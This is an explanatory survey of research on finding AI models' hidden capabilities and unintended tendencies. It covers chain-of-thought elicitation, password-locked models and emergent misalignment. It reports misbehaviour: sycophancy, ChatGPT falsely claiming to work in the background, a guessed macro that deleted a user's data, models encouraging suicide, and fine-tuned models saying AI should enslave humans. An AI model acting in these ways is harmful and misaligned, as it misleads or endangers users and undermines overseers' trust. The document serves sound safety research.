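Ruan and colleagues found that scores tend to rise together, so if a planned model is likely to do much better on standard tests, it will probably also be better at many things nobody has tested. But this doesn't tell us which things, and it is even less useful for forecasting tendencies. OpenAI's models started mentioning goblins because of a reward in their training, so a forecast of their test scores would not have predicted it.

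## How do researchers find out what a trained model can do?

No set of tests can cover everything a general model might do, so people discover many abilities by trying things on the finished model. Researchers mostly share these discoveries as anecdotes, so many go unrecorded. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people working on them, 16 of which were new.

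A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the model may lack the ability or the test may have hidden it. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Qwen model on the school maths problems of GSM8K, with one solved problem in the prompt as an example. The model could do the maths but didn't copy the example's format, so it scored 3.0% when software looked for the answer after the marker used in the example. It scored 86.9% when the researchers asked it to state its final answer as a number.

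Chance can also hide an ability. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds at a task one time in five will still fail twelve times in a row about 7% of the time, so a run of failures doesn't prove that it can't do the task. Researchers therefore use elicitation, which means varying the prompt, allowing more attempts, providing tools or training the model a little further.

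### Asking for the steps

The best-known success of elicitation is chain-of-thought prompting. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced it by adding intermediate steps to the examples in the prompt. In one example, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. When the example gave only the answer, 11, the model answered 27. When the example first explained that two cans of three make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model worked through the apples in the same way and got the correct answer, 9.

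Eight examples like this raised the score of the largest PaLM model on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%. The method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

Wei and colleagues tried three variations to find out why the steps helped:

- **Dots instead of steps:** The model wrote as many dots as there were characters in the equation it needed. This didn't help, so extra computation alone wasn't the reason.
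- **Steps after the answer:** This didn't help either, so the examples weren't just reminding the model of relevant knowledge.
- **Only the equation:** This helped with problems of one or two steps, but not much on GSM8K, where turning the question into an equation is the hard part.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the examples weren't necessary. They put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer and let the model continue. They then gave it back its own reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". An instruction-following version of GPT-3 improved from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. On MultiArith, a set of easier arithmetic problems, they compared 16 wordings, including these:

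| Text at the start of the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| (nothing) | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

The phrase also improved the original GPT-3's results, about two years after OpenAI had introduced the model. Two other researchers had tried a similar phrase in 2021, but they treated it as a prompt for one kind of problem and didn't measure its effect across different tasks.

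The 78.7% score was still an underestimate, because the same model scored 93.0% when given eight worked examples that included the steps. Researchers can't try every wording, so they can't tell from prompting alone whether they have reached a model's limit. A prompt that works well on one task can also lower scores on another. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, asking for steps reduced the score from 68.8% to 64.6%, partly because the model sometimes chose several options.

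### When models reason without being asked

Developers later trained models to write out their reasoning by default. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with reinforcement learning. The company started from a pretrained model and gave it maths, programming and logic problems whose answers software could check. The prompt asked for reasoning and then an answer, but DeepSeek didn't show the model what good reasoning looks like.

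For each problem, the model made 16 attempts. Each attempt earned a reward *r*, mainly for a correct answer, and the training algorithm compared it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here std is the standard deviation. If four attempts are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each right attempt counts for about 1.73 in training and each wrong one for about −0.58. Over the course of training, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (Whether such training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable is a separate dispute.)

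Asking reasoning models to think step by step has little effect on their accuracy. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, using 198 difficult science questions with 25 attempts at each. Two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, improved by about 3%, while Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 got about 3% worse. The instruction made answers take 20 to 80% longer. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, smaller models can now use chain of thought too, partly because developers fine-tune them for it.

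The older style of prompt can even make a model look weaker. Pushkin and colleagues tested Mathstral, a small 2024 model tuned for mathematics. It never scored above 74.2% with worked examples from the GSM8K training set, but it scored 83.8% with the bare question. The researchers think the examples lowered its score because the model copied their unfamiliar style. Examples the model had written itself did much less harm, which supports this explanation. Developers had continued to report results using worked examples as standard, so some published scores were probably too low.

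Researchers can also bring out these models' abilities without long written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models solved as many problems or more when researchers made them skip this reasoning but allowed them many attempts.

### Large test collections, and what is left when models pass them

Prompting experiments usually start with a task someone already has in mind. Broad collections of tasks such as BIG-bench and MMLU let researchers test every new model in the same way. This can reveal strengths and weaknesses nobody was looking for, but only on tasks someone thought to include. A low score doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, because scores also depend on the prompts and tools the testers used.

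These collections stop being informative once several models score close to 100%, a problem researchers call saturation. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations wanted to know whether they could still learn from how a model solves an easy problem.

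The researchers used past results to simulate saturation. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and treated a question as saturated if the three strongest models in one period had all answered it correctly. Then they tried to predict how well models from the next period would do on the remaining, harder questions, using only transcripts of those models' correct answers to saturated questions. The transcripts included any reasoning and tool use.

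To measure ability, they used item response theory, which estimates each model's ability $\theta$ and each question's difficulty *b* from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version of the theory,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals the model's ability, and a 73% chance if the question is one unit easier.

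The best method was to have a language model compare two transcripts at a time and judge which showed more ability. Across science, maths, programming and cybersecurity, its mean squared error was 0.26, or about half a unit of ability. Assuming that the new models were as good as the average older one gave an error of 1.37, or about 1.2 units. Methods based on a transcript's length and style, or on scoring each transcript separately, weren't reliably better than that assumption.

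The judge's improvement was statistically clear only in programming and cybersecurity. It also underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models in the study, which appeared in early 2025, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. In the simple version of the theory, an error of that size means predicting that a model will solve only 5 to 11% of the questions at a level where it can actually solve half. Removing the written reasoning from the transcripts reduced the error, but it remained large. A method like this can keep a test useful for longer while models improve in familiar ways, but it can badly underestimate a new kind of model.

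### A video model that solves mazes

Researchers can also give a model tasks that have nothing to do with its intended use. Google's Veo 3 makes short videos from a written description, with an optional image as the first frame. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it to solve visual problems. For a maze, for example, the first frame showed a red circle at the start and a green one at the goal. The text asked for a video in which the red circle slides along the white path to the green one.

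The researchers generated 18,384 videos in total. They first tried 62 different tasks, from colouring black-and-white pictures to rolling a burrito, with 12 attempts at each. That accounts for only 744 of the videos. The researchers judged these themselves and took even one success as a sign that Veo 3 had the ability. They then measured seven tasks more carefully. These are some of the results when the model had ten attempts and the best one counted:

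| Task | Veo 3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Solving mazes on a 5-by-5 grid | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Lining up all the animals in a picture, with none missing or added | Up to 93% | Veo 2 was around chance |
| Tracing edges (1 is perfect) | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialised system |
| Separating objects from one another (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor |

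Taking the best of ten attempts is a good way to find an ability, but it gives little information about how reliable the model is. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model with a 14% chance of success on each attempt would solve 78% of them within ten attempts.

The researchers could easily have missed some of Veo 3's abilities if they had tried only one prompt, because small details of the request mattered a great deal. When they asked Veo 3 to complete symmetrical patterns, the best wording beat the worst by 40 percentage points on recognisable shapes and by 64 on random patterns. Veo 3 also separated objects better against a green background than a white one, possibly because many videos use green screens.

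It was also unclear which part of the system had solved a problem. A language model rewrites each prompt before it reaches Veo 3, and the researchers think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They also gave several key tasks, including the mazes and the symmetrical patterns, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a separate language model. It couldn't reliably solve them from the image, which makes it more likely that the video model solved them. This test doesn't establish whether Veo 3's training videos included solved mazes.

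Wiedemer and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, even for tasks where it failed, such as showing how to fold laundry. This is reasonable, but it means that this kind of study can't show that an ability is missing. The most informative failures were on visual analogies. Veo 3 could apply a change of colour or size to a new object, but when it had to reflect or rotate one, it scored below the 33% or so expected from guessing, so something was consistently leading it to wrong answers.

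### Models that invent the tests

People can think of only so many tasks. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, handed this work to a language model. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", and the two can be copies of the same model. The process repeats four steps:

1. The scientist sees a random selection from an archive of earlier tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
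2. It proposes a new type of task and writes a program containing specific problems, instructions and a way to score the answers. It adjusts the difficulty after seeing how the subject does.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The program scores the answers, or a language model does so if there is no single right answer, and the results go into the archive.

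The researchers ran this loop 5,000 times with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in both roles. The loop produced 1,330 new tasks, which fell into 25 groups, and cost about 10 cents per task. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic riddle that the researchers couldn't find online, but failed at some very simple tasks. One task was to take a sentence about a fox and a lazy dog, reverse the word order, capitalise every word and replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o did the first two steps but didn't replace "dog".

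To check the quality of the results, Lu and colleagues surveyed people, who considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also compared the automatic scores with human judgements of whether an answer was correct, using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*P* is the share of answers the system marked correct that people also judged correct, and *R* is the share of answers people judged correct that the system also marked correct. The F1 score was 0.86 out of 1. The system marked slightly too many answers correct, and agreement was lower on very difficult tasks.

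In one of the paper's own examples of surprising success, GPT-4o had to identify an object from descriptions of its front, side and top. The front view is 7 units high, with a 3-unit triangle on top of a 4-unit square, but the side view is only 5 units high. No object fits both views, yet GPT-4o confidently described a pyramid. An evaluator who relied on the archive without reading the tasks would have counted this as evidence of spatial reasoning.

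The method can find things no one has thought of, but its results depend on which tasks the scientist model judges interesting. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 took over as scientist, it produced 2,873 tasks for GPT-4o, many of them stranger, such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echo. Even after 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o as scientist, about a fifth of its proposals were still new, so the search was far from complete. The search also covered only written tasks with a single reply. The system records a consistent failure as a weakness, but it doesn't search for a better prompt, so it can't distinguish a missing ability from one that the instructions failed to bring out.

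### A little training as a test

If prompts don't work, researchers can fine-tune the model on a few examples of the task and see whether the ability appears. To check how well this works, they need a model with a known ability that is hard to reach by prompting. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. The researchers then tried to recover those abilities without the password.

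Fine-tuning on a small number of high-quality solutions was often enough, even when the solutions covered a narrower area than the abilities the researchers wanted to recover. When they had no solutions but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably. The researchers point out that these artificial locks differ from the reasons ordinary models fail to show an ability, so the same methods may not work on ordinary models.

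Fine-tuning might teach a model the ability it is supposed to reveal, a problem that prompting mostly avoids. The amount of training gives some indication of whether this happened. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples was enough to match the reasoning performance of OpenAI's o1-preview, and argues that the model must already have learned to reason during pretraining. That is plausible, since 1,000 examples are very few compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining, but the small number of examples doesn't show that fine-tuning added nothing.

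Researchers can get stronger evidence that a model already had an ability by fine-tuning it without human answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning without any human labels could match or beat fine-tuning with them on a variety of tasks. Since no person supplied the right answers, the model probably already had most of what it needed for those tasks.

In other cases, fine-tuning does seem to add to what a model can do. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments in which some abilities of image models rose above their pretrained level during fine-tuning. Some gains were temporary, so a test of the finished model could miss an ability the model had earlier in training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework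 for separating what fine-tuning teaches a model from the existing abilities it brings out, and tests it on simplified models.

Of all these methods, fine-tuning gives the best evidence that a model lacks an ability. If the model still fails after training on good examples, a poor prompt or an unfamiliar format is probably not the cause. But more examples or different training settings might still work. Fine-tuning also requires someone to supply the examples or at least recognise a good answer, which is hardest for abilities that people don't have themselves.

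## How do researchers find tendencies that nobody intended?

Researchers test an ability by setting a task and checking the answers. It is less obvious where to look for a tendency, because it can show up in an answer to any question, even a correct answer. Researchers can write many questions about a tendency they already suspect, read conversations that people have had with a model, or use software to search for prompts that set off strange behaviour. They also find some tendencies by accident.

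### Tests that models write

People take a long time to write good test questions. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write them instead. The researchers chose a tendency, a model generated a large set of questions about it, and people checked samples of them. Those people mostly agreed with the model's labels for which answers showed the tendency.

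One of these tendencies was sycophancy, or agreeing with users whatever they think. The prompts made the user's opinion clear and then asked a question about philosophy, politics or language research. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer.

Other researchers soon reused the questions. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that sycophancy rose by 19.8% between the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of Google's PaLM, and by a further 10.0% in the 540-billion-parameter version. Fine-tuning meant to teach the models to follow written instructions also increased sycophancy, although that training has nothing to do with opinions.

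The effect of size doesn't hold for every family of models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 rebuttal by the blogger nostalgebraist titled "OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size". *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) tested sycophancy differently, by challenging a model's answer to see whether the model backed down. On this test, sycophancy increased with size in Alibaba's Qwen models and did not fall with size in Meta's Llama 2.

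These tests don't measure quite the same thing. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses both kinds, plus a third based on posts from people asking an online forum whether they were in the wrong. In the third test, a model counts as sycophantic if it excuses someone whom the forum blamed, or if it excuses both people in a dispute when each tells their side. A model could easily agree with a user's politics and still stick to its answer on a maths problem, so readers need to know which test was used to interpret a claim about sycophancy and model size.

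Newer tools can generate whole situations. In one from Anthropic, an AI agent invents scenarios and acts them out with the model under test, playing the user and simulating the results of any software the model tries to use. Another model scores the transcripts. But someone still has to tell the agent which behaviour to look for, so it can miss behaviours that nobody would anticipate, such as the goblins.

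### Conversations that go badly

OpenAI has tried to find problems without naming them first. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, starts from the idea that people react when a model's answers don't help them, even if they can't tell what went wrong. The method has three steps:

1. Reasoning models, which OpenAI calls AI judges, read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it, and pick out those where the user's mood gets worse.
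2. The judges work out whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change, and quote the evidence.
3. AI models group the diagnoses to show which problems keep coming up.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Mood therefore helps researchers choose which conversations to check, but OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates. If 2% of other conversations contained a violation, about 4% of the selected ones would, and the other 96% would be false leads. Most of the work is in checking the selected conversations.

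A standard test would probably miss some of the problems. ChatGPT told one user that it was working in the background and promised delivery times, although it couldn't do such work, and the user waited for hours. Another user's request for a spreadsheet macro was ambiguous. ChatGPT guessed at the meaning, and the macro deleted all the user's data. In a third conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help, which would have been harmless in a single reply.

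A judge also found a possible romance scam by luck. A user had asked ChatGPT to polish increasingly desperate messages asking someone for a gift card. The judge flagged the conversation because it mistook the distress in the messages for the user's own, and it identified the possible scam only afterward.

To check the method, OpenAI compared the results for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Without being told what to expect, the judges detected differences that people had already noticed, such as GPT-5's less chatty tone. On a separate set of labelled conversations, GPT-5 was better than the older o3 at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and o3 was better than o1. This suggests that the method will improve with better models, but the first comparison tested it only on differences that were already public.

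One advantage of studying real conversations is that the model has no test to recognise. However, this approach depends on unhappy users to reveal problems. Many people enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model might leave few signs of trouble. Researchers also can't find a problem this way until someone has run into it.

### Searching for strange prompts

Outside researchers usually can't read users' conversations with a company's models, but they can download open models and search for problems themselves. For *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) at the AI research organisation Transluce searched six recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and two versions of Qwen3.6. In July 2026 they published more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour, with over 175,000 transcripts.

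Some of the patterns are merely odd, such as DeepSeek's model sometimes answering in Russian when asked in English about the ethics of an overcrowded lifeboat. Others are dangerous: one model gave self-harm instructions to a user who wanted a ritual to seal a friendship, and another encouraged suicide when a user was worried about the cost of their medical care. A third made a sexual advance to a user who asked about cleaning kitchen tiles.

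The researchers looked for behaviour that a single message could set off, and found the messages in two ways. One method used access to the model's internals to repeatedly change a prompt so that the behaviour became more likely. The other generated and tested a very large number of prompts, which did not require that access.

A third model, Gemma 4 31B, then used a list of yes-or-no questions to judge whether each response showed the behaviour. The list was difficult to write because an automated search will also find responses that the list wrongly counts. An early version of the self-harm list counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the search turned up responses that gave this advice.

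To repair a list of questions, a person read and labelled the transcripts that the search had found. Where the judge's labels differed from the person's, an AI agent rewrote the questions. The researchers repeated this until the labels consistently matched.

They then grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many new responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some behaviours appear almost every time, and others appear in about 1% of responses. Someone who tried a prompt with a 1% rate ten times would probably see nothing unusual, but if a million people sent it, about 10,000 would get the bad response.

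These rates apply to prompts that a search selected, so they don't measure how often ordinary users run into such behaviour. The search also covered only certain broad areas, such as misinformation, harmful advice and false claims about what the model had done. Because it used single messages, it couldn't have found a habit like repeating the same offer in eight replies.

Chowdhury and colleagues don't know why the models behave in these ways. They suggest changing parts of the prompts, tracing the behaviour to training data and examining the models' internals.

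### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI was able to trace its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a cause because it had the training records as well as the finished models. The habit first came to light after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included in the check.

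The first real clue came some months later, with GPT-5.4. Responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore nearly 80 times as frequent with that personality as without it. The model had been instructed to use playful language with this personality, which explained some of the difference, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next.

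OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs produced during reinforcement learning. For the same task, it compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy was higher for outputs that mentioned the creatures. This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of goblins became more common with those instructions, they increased by almost the same proportion without them.

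OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop in which some of the rewarded outputs later became examples for fine-tuning. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it needed an explicit instruction in Codex to avoid the creatures. Few unintended tendencies have such a complete explanation, although OpenAI doesn't report training a comparison model without the reward, which would have been the most direct test.

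### A discovery made by accident

Training on one narrow task can also make a model broadly misaligned, which is much worse than a verbal habit. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 after fine-tuning a model on insecure code. They discovered it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) retells the discovery and adds new experiments.

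Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning to the user. As intended, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But when they asked it harmless questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans.

Another copy of GPT-4o scored how harmful each answer was, and the researchers left out answers that made no sense. On eight questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

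The researchers had picked those eight questions because they gave interesting results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. The effect still appeared, but less often than the better-known figure suggests.

To find out what caused the hostility, Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of comparison model:

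- **Secure code:** The training was very similar, but the code was safe.
- **Insecure code on request:** The code had the same flaws, but the user had asked for them, for example to teach a class.
- **Harmful requests:** The model learned to stop refusing harmful requests, with no insecure code involved.

None of them became broadly hostile in the same way. The second comparison is the most informative because the code was identical, so the researchers suggested that the model was responding to the apparent intention behind the answers. The insecure-code model still usually refused openly harmful requests, which indicates that it had not simply lost its restraint.

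Fine-tuning on lists of numbers instead of code can also make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, and it often added numbers like 666 and 911. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on almost 15,000 of these lists. This copy also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the format of the question resembled the training data. Lists from an ordinary GPT-4o had almost no such effect.

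The format mattered for the insecure-code models too. They gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them as Python code, so a developer could miss the problem. *Conditional misalignment* describes a version of GPT-4o that researchers fine-tuned first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It did almost perfectly on the usual eight questions, but it still gave many misaligned answers to two of them when the prompt also contained instructions about coding.

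### Why one bad habit might bring others

The most popular explanation is that models learn personas during pretraining. A model can predict text better if it infers what kind of person wrote it, because someone who is careless or malicious on one subject is often the same on others. The author's character is a hidden cause of the text, like the opinion behind a film review. Researchers call a character that a model can represent in this way a persona. If fine-tuning on sabotaged code makes the model's default persona malicious, its answers to every other question could change. Writing flawed code because a teacher asked for it isn't evidence of bad character, so fine-tuning on such code should be less likely to have this effect.

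A simpler possibility is that training adjusts whichever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights also happen to affect other behaviour. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to decide between the two explanations by looking for the persona before any harmful fine-tuning.

Nadaf ran the same responses through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Only the description changed, so any difference in the model's activations came from it. Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, and found that the differences lay in similar directions. Their overlap was 0.51 on a scale where 1 means complete overlap, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

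Together, these shared directions form a "subspace", a small part of the space of possible activations. To remove it, Nadaf changed the activations *h* at several layers like this:

$$h \leftarrow h - UU^{\top}h$$

The columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, so the formula deletes whatever part of *h* lies within it. Nadaf did this throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. In a separate experiment, Nadaf added the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had received no harmful training. These are the results, with random directions for comparison:

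| Intervention | Persona subspace | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removed only after fine-tuning | Misalignment fell by 36% | No reduction |
| Added to the original model | Up to 45.4% misaligned answers | No misaligned answers |

The last row is strong evidence that the model could already produce a broadly hostile character. The first row is harder to interpret, because the fine-tuned model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained to give. Nadaf couldn't rule out that removing the subspace had left it unable to represent any bad character.

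The experiment covers only one model, which was also a poor example of the original effect. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% when the training data gave a good reason for the flaws. Betley and colleagues had found the opposite in GPT-4o.

Nadaf also started from a finished chat model, so the subspace could have come from later training instead of pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined pretraining directly, using checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. A model at this stage doesn't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it descriptions of a harmful or harmless character called Alex and compared its activations as it continued each description.

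Researchers could find directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil and sycophancy after only 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model couldn't write coherently enough for the method to work. Adding these early directions to the activations of the finished chat model still shifted its answers towards the same traits. But the directions changed a good deal during the rest of pretraining, and the one for humour had barely formed by the end.

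Betley and colleagues also took a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned it on insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers when they presented the questions as part of a programming task, so the effect doesn't require training in good behaviour after pretraining. The exact rate of misaligned answers is uncertain, because an answer could be both hostile and a piece of insecure code.

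### Changing what the model saw in pretraining

If the misalignment draws on what a model learned in pretraining, changing the pretraining data should change how far it spreads. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using a small model and artificial data arranged by subject and task. Each task had two acceptable answers. In one, the model could give either the last item in a sequence or the first.

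The researchers arbitrarily called one answer aligned and the other misaligned, and pretrained models on different mixtures of the two. They then trained each model to give the aligned answer everywhere. Finally, they fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer for one task in one subject, and measured how much more often it gave that answer in other subjects.

The spread roughly doubled on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%, as the share of misaligned answers in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%. It stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest task, whatever the mixture. Pretraining can therefore leave an effect that later training hides, at least for tasks the model hasn't learned well. The "misaligned" answers weren't harmful, so the experiment tests how a change spreads and can't explain why a model would become hostile.

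Other explanations remain open. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that training on insecure code weakens the effects of the model's earlier training in good behaviour. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart. They had models answer a questionnaire about morality as each of 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its general knowledge showed no clear decline.

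In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions that people had posted online. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some, which is hard to explain by bad intentions alone. They could also partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers, because the original model's activations on a question explained 20 to 50% of the variation in how its answers scored after fine-tuning.

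### When narrow training doesn't spread

Many models barely show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on secure and insecure code. They had the models complete 240 sentences, such as one about what to do after a betrayal. They repeated the training with a second random seed and looked for a clear difference between the secure and insecure versions.

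Only a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, became misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed. GPT-4o again showed the effect.

Model size probably doesn't strictly limit misalignment, because the training data matters too. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice made models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters misaligned, at rates of up to 40%. Insecure code may just be a weak trigger for smaller models.

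Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, they could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues were more pessimistic about this approach because their Qwen model's coding skill kept improving after misalignment began. The two results may be compatible. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if its misalignment wasn't statistically significant, so they could have missed a small effect.

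When misalignment does spread, it spreads unevenly. In ordinary language, Askin and colleagues found that it carried over more strongly to the same task in a new subject than to a new task in the same subject. For example, a model fine-tuned to be a bad medical tutor is more likely to become a bad finance tutor than to write misleading summaries of medical texts.

Some findings about emergent misalignment may come from superficial features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage*, and their models at first seemed to recover quickly when trained on good examples. Most of that recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length.

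Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, object that most studies still measure misalignment with a few questions and a single score. The score changes with the questions, the judge and the cut-off for a bad answer. It can also make a model that has only become less competent look misaligned. Their test has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. It leaves out any question too close to the fine-tuning data, such as a request for malware when the model was trained on insecure code.

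They applied it to eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models could misbehave at almost the same overall rate but in very different ways. Similarly, in an earlier study they cite, models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate people's privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations.

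## What can be discovered by examining a model's internals?

A behavioural test shows only how a model responds to the inputs someone tries. Researchers can also study the numbers inside the model, which is how they found the sentiment neuron, the representation of the board in OthelloGPT and the persona subspace. In each case they had some idea of what to look for. A probe for the colours of Othello discs can't show what else the network tracks, so finding a property nobody has thought of requires methods that don't start from a guess.

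### Early discoveries in images and proteins

Some early discoveries came from plotting where attention heads get their information. In 2021 Mathilde Caron and colleagues at Facebook trained an image model called DINO on photographs without labels. One copy of the network saw a small part of a photograph and learned to produce the same output as another copy that saw more of it. When the researchers plotted which parts of a photograph the last layer's attention heads drew on, the plots showed the outlines of the main objects, although the training data contained no outlines. The researchers then compared the plots with outlines drawn by people. The overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) was about 46%, against 27% for a similar network trained on labelled photographs and 22% for an untrained one.

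OpenAI's CLIP learned to match images with their captions. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues studied its neurons by looking at the images that activated each one most strongly. One neuron responded to photographs of Donald Trump, drawings of him, and his written name. The researchers sorted images into categories by hand, measured the neuron's activation for each category, and found that it responded more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence. Because pictures and writing activated the same neurons, the researchers suspected that written words could mislead the model. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

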